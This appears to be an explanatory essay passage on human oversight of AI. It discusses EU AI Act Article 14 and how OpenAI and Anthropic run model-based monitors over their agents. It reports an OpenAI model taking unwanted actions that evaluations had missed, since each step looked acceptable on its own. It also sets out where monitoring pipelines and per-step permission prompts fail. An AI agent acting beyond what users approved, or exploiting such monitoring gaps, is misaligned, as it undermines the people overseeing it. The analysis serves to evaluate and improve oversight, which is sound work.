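One reasonable reply to Green is that people supervise some systems better than others. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people who were better than the AI at a task improved on its results, so an experienced caseworker might provide real protection against a weak algorithm. This counts against a general claim that human oversight fails. It supports testing overseers more than abandoning them, and such testing is close to what Green proposes.

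The other reply is that oversight gives people rights as well as catching errors. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to an official who can change the result. This is useful even if the official would never have found the mistake alone, because the claimant can point it out. But it does not help with errors that the affected person cannot see, such as a password recorded in a log.

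Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or border control. It would not normally apply to an online shop's coding agent. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the first will not apply until December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

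- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

These duties answer part of Green's criticism, because they make the provider responsible for giving overseers suitable tools. A system that gives an official only a score and an "approve" button would probably not meet the standard. But Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and does not itself require testing whether overseers catch known errors. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since the physicians in the ChatGPT trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and bad advice still lowered their scores.

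The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other features to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, much as some software standards require two people to agree on a change. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

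As with any pair of checks, the second person helps less if both people misjudge the same matches. Having each person examine the images before seeing the system's result might make shared mistakes less likely.

### How AI developers monitor their own agents

AI developers can't have people watch everything their agents do, so they use other models as monitors. Some monitors can stop an agent while it works. Others work offline, reading the record afterwards and sending suspicious cases to a person.

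OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model the company had trained for very long tasks took unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that judges the whole course of a session, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. A permission prompt for a single command can miss such a sequence for the same reason. If the monitor finds a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

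OpenAI tested the monitor and other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that they caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It gives no miss rate, number of cases or false-block rate. OpenAI already knew about these situations, so the replay can't show how well the monitor detects new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. That adjustment could also raise the miss rate, which outsiders can't check without published figures.

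The monitor's alerts go to the user, who may be no better at judging them than at judging ordinary prompts. But alerts should be rarer than prompts, and a higher proportion of them should flag real problems. If most alerts are justified, the prevalence effect implies that users will take more care over each one.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded offline monitoring beyond high-risk evaluations and training to cover most other internal use of its frontier agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, describes a process in which a second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 sessions a week to researchers for manual review. It also notes that the monitoring does not cover all use of agents.

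Fifty sessions a week is a manageable load. If each takes half an hour, the reviewers need 25 hours between them, so they have time to read properly. But they can judge only what the earlier stages send them. The share of dangerous sessions that the whole process catches is a product:

share monitored × share flagged × share kept by the filter × share recognised by a person

If the four stages have success rates of 90%, 90%, 80% and 80% (invented figures), the process catches about 52% of dangerous sessions, even though no single rate looks poor. Each rate must apply to the dangerous sessions passed on by the previous stage, and dangerous sessions may be more common among unmonitored sessions.

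As of early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had published partial results for offline monitoring. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks then reached a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, that result provides little information about subtle cases. Neither company had published a miss rate for the complete process, from an agent's action to a person's decision. Companies could measure one by inserting artificial attacks at the start and counting how many a reviewer escalates. They would also need to report how long escalation takes, because offline monitoring may find damage, such as a deleted database, days after it happens.
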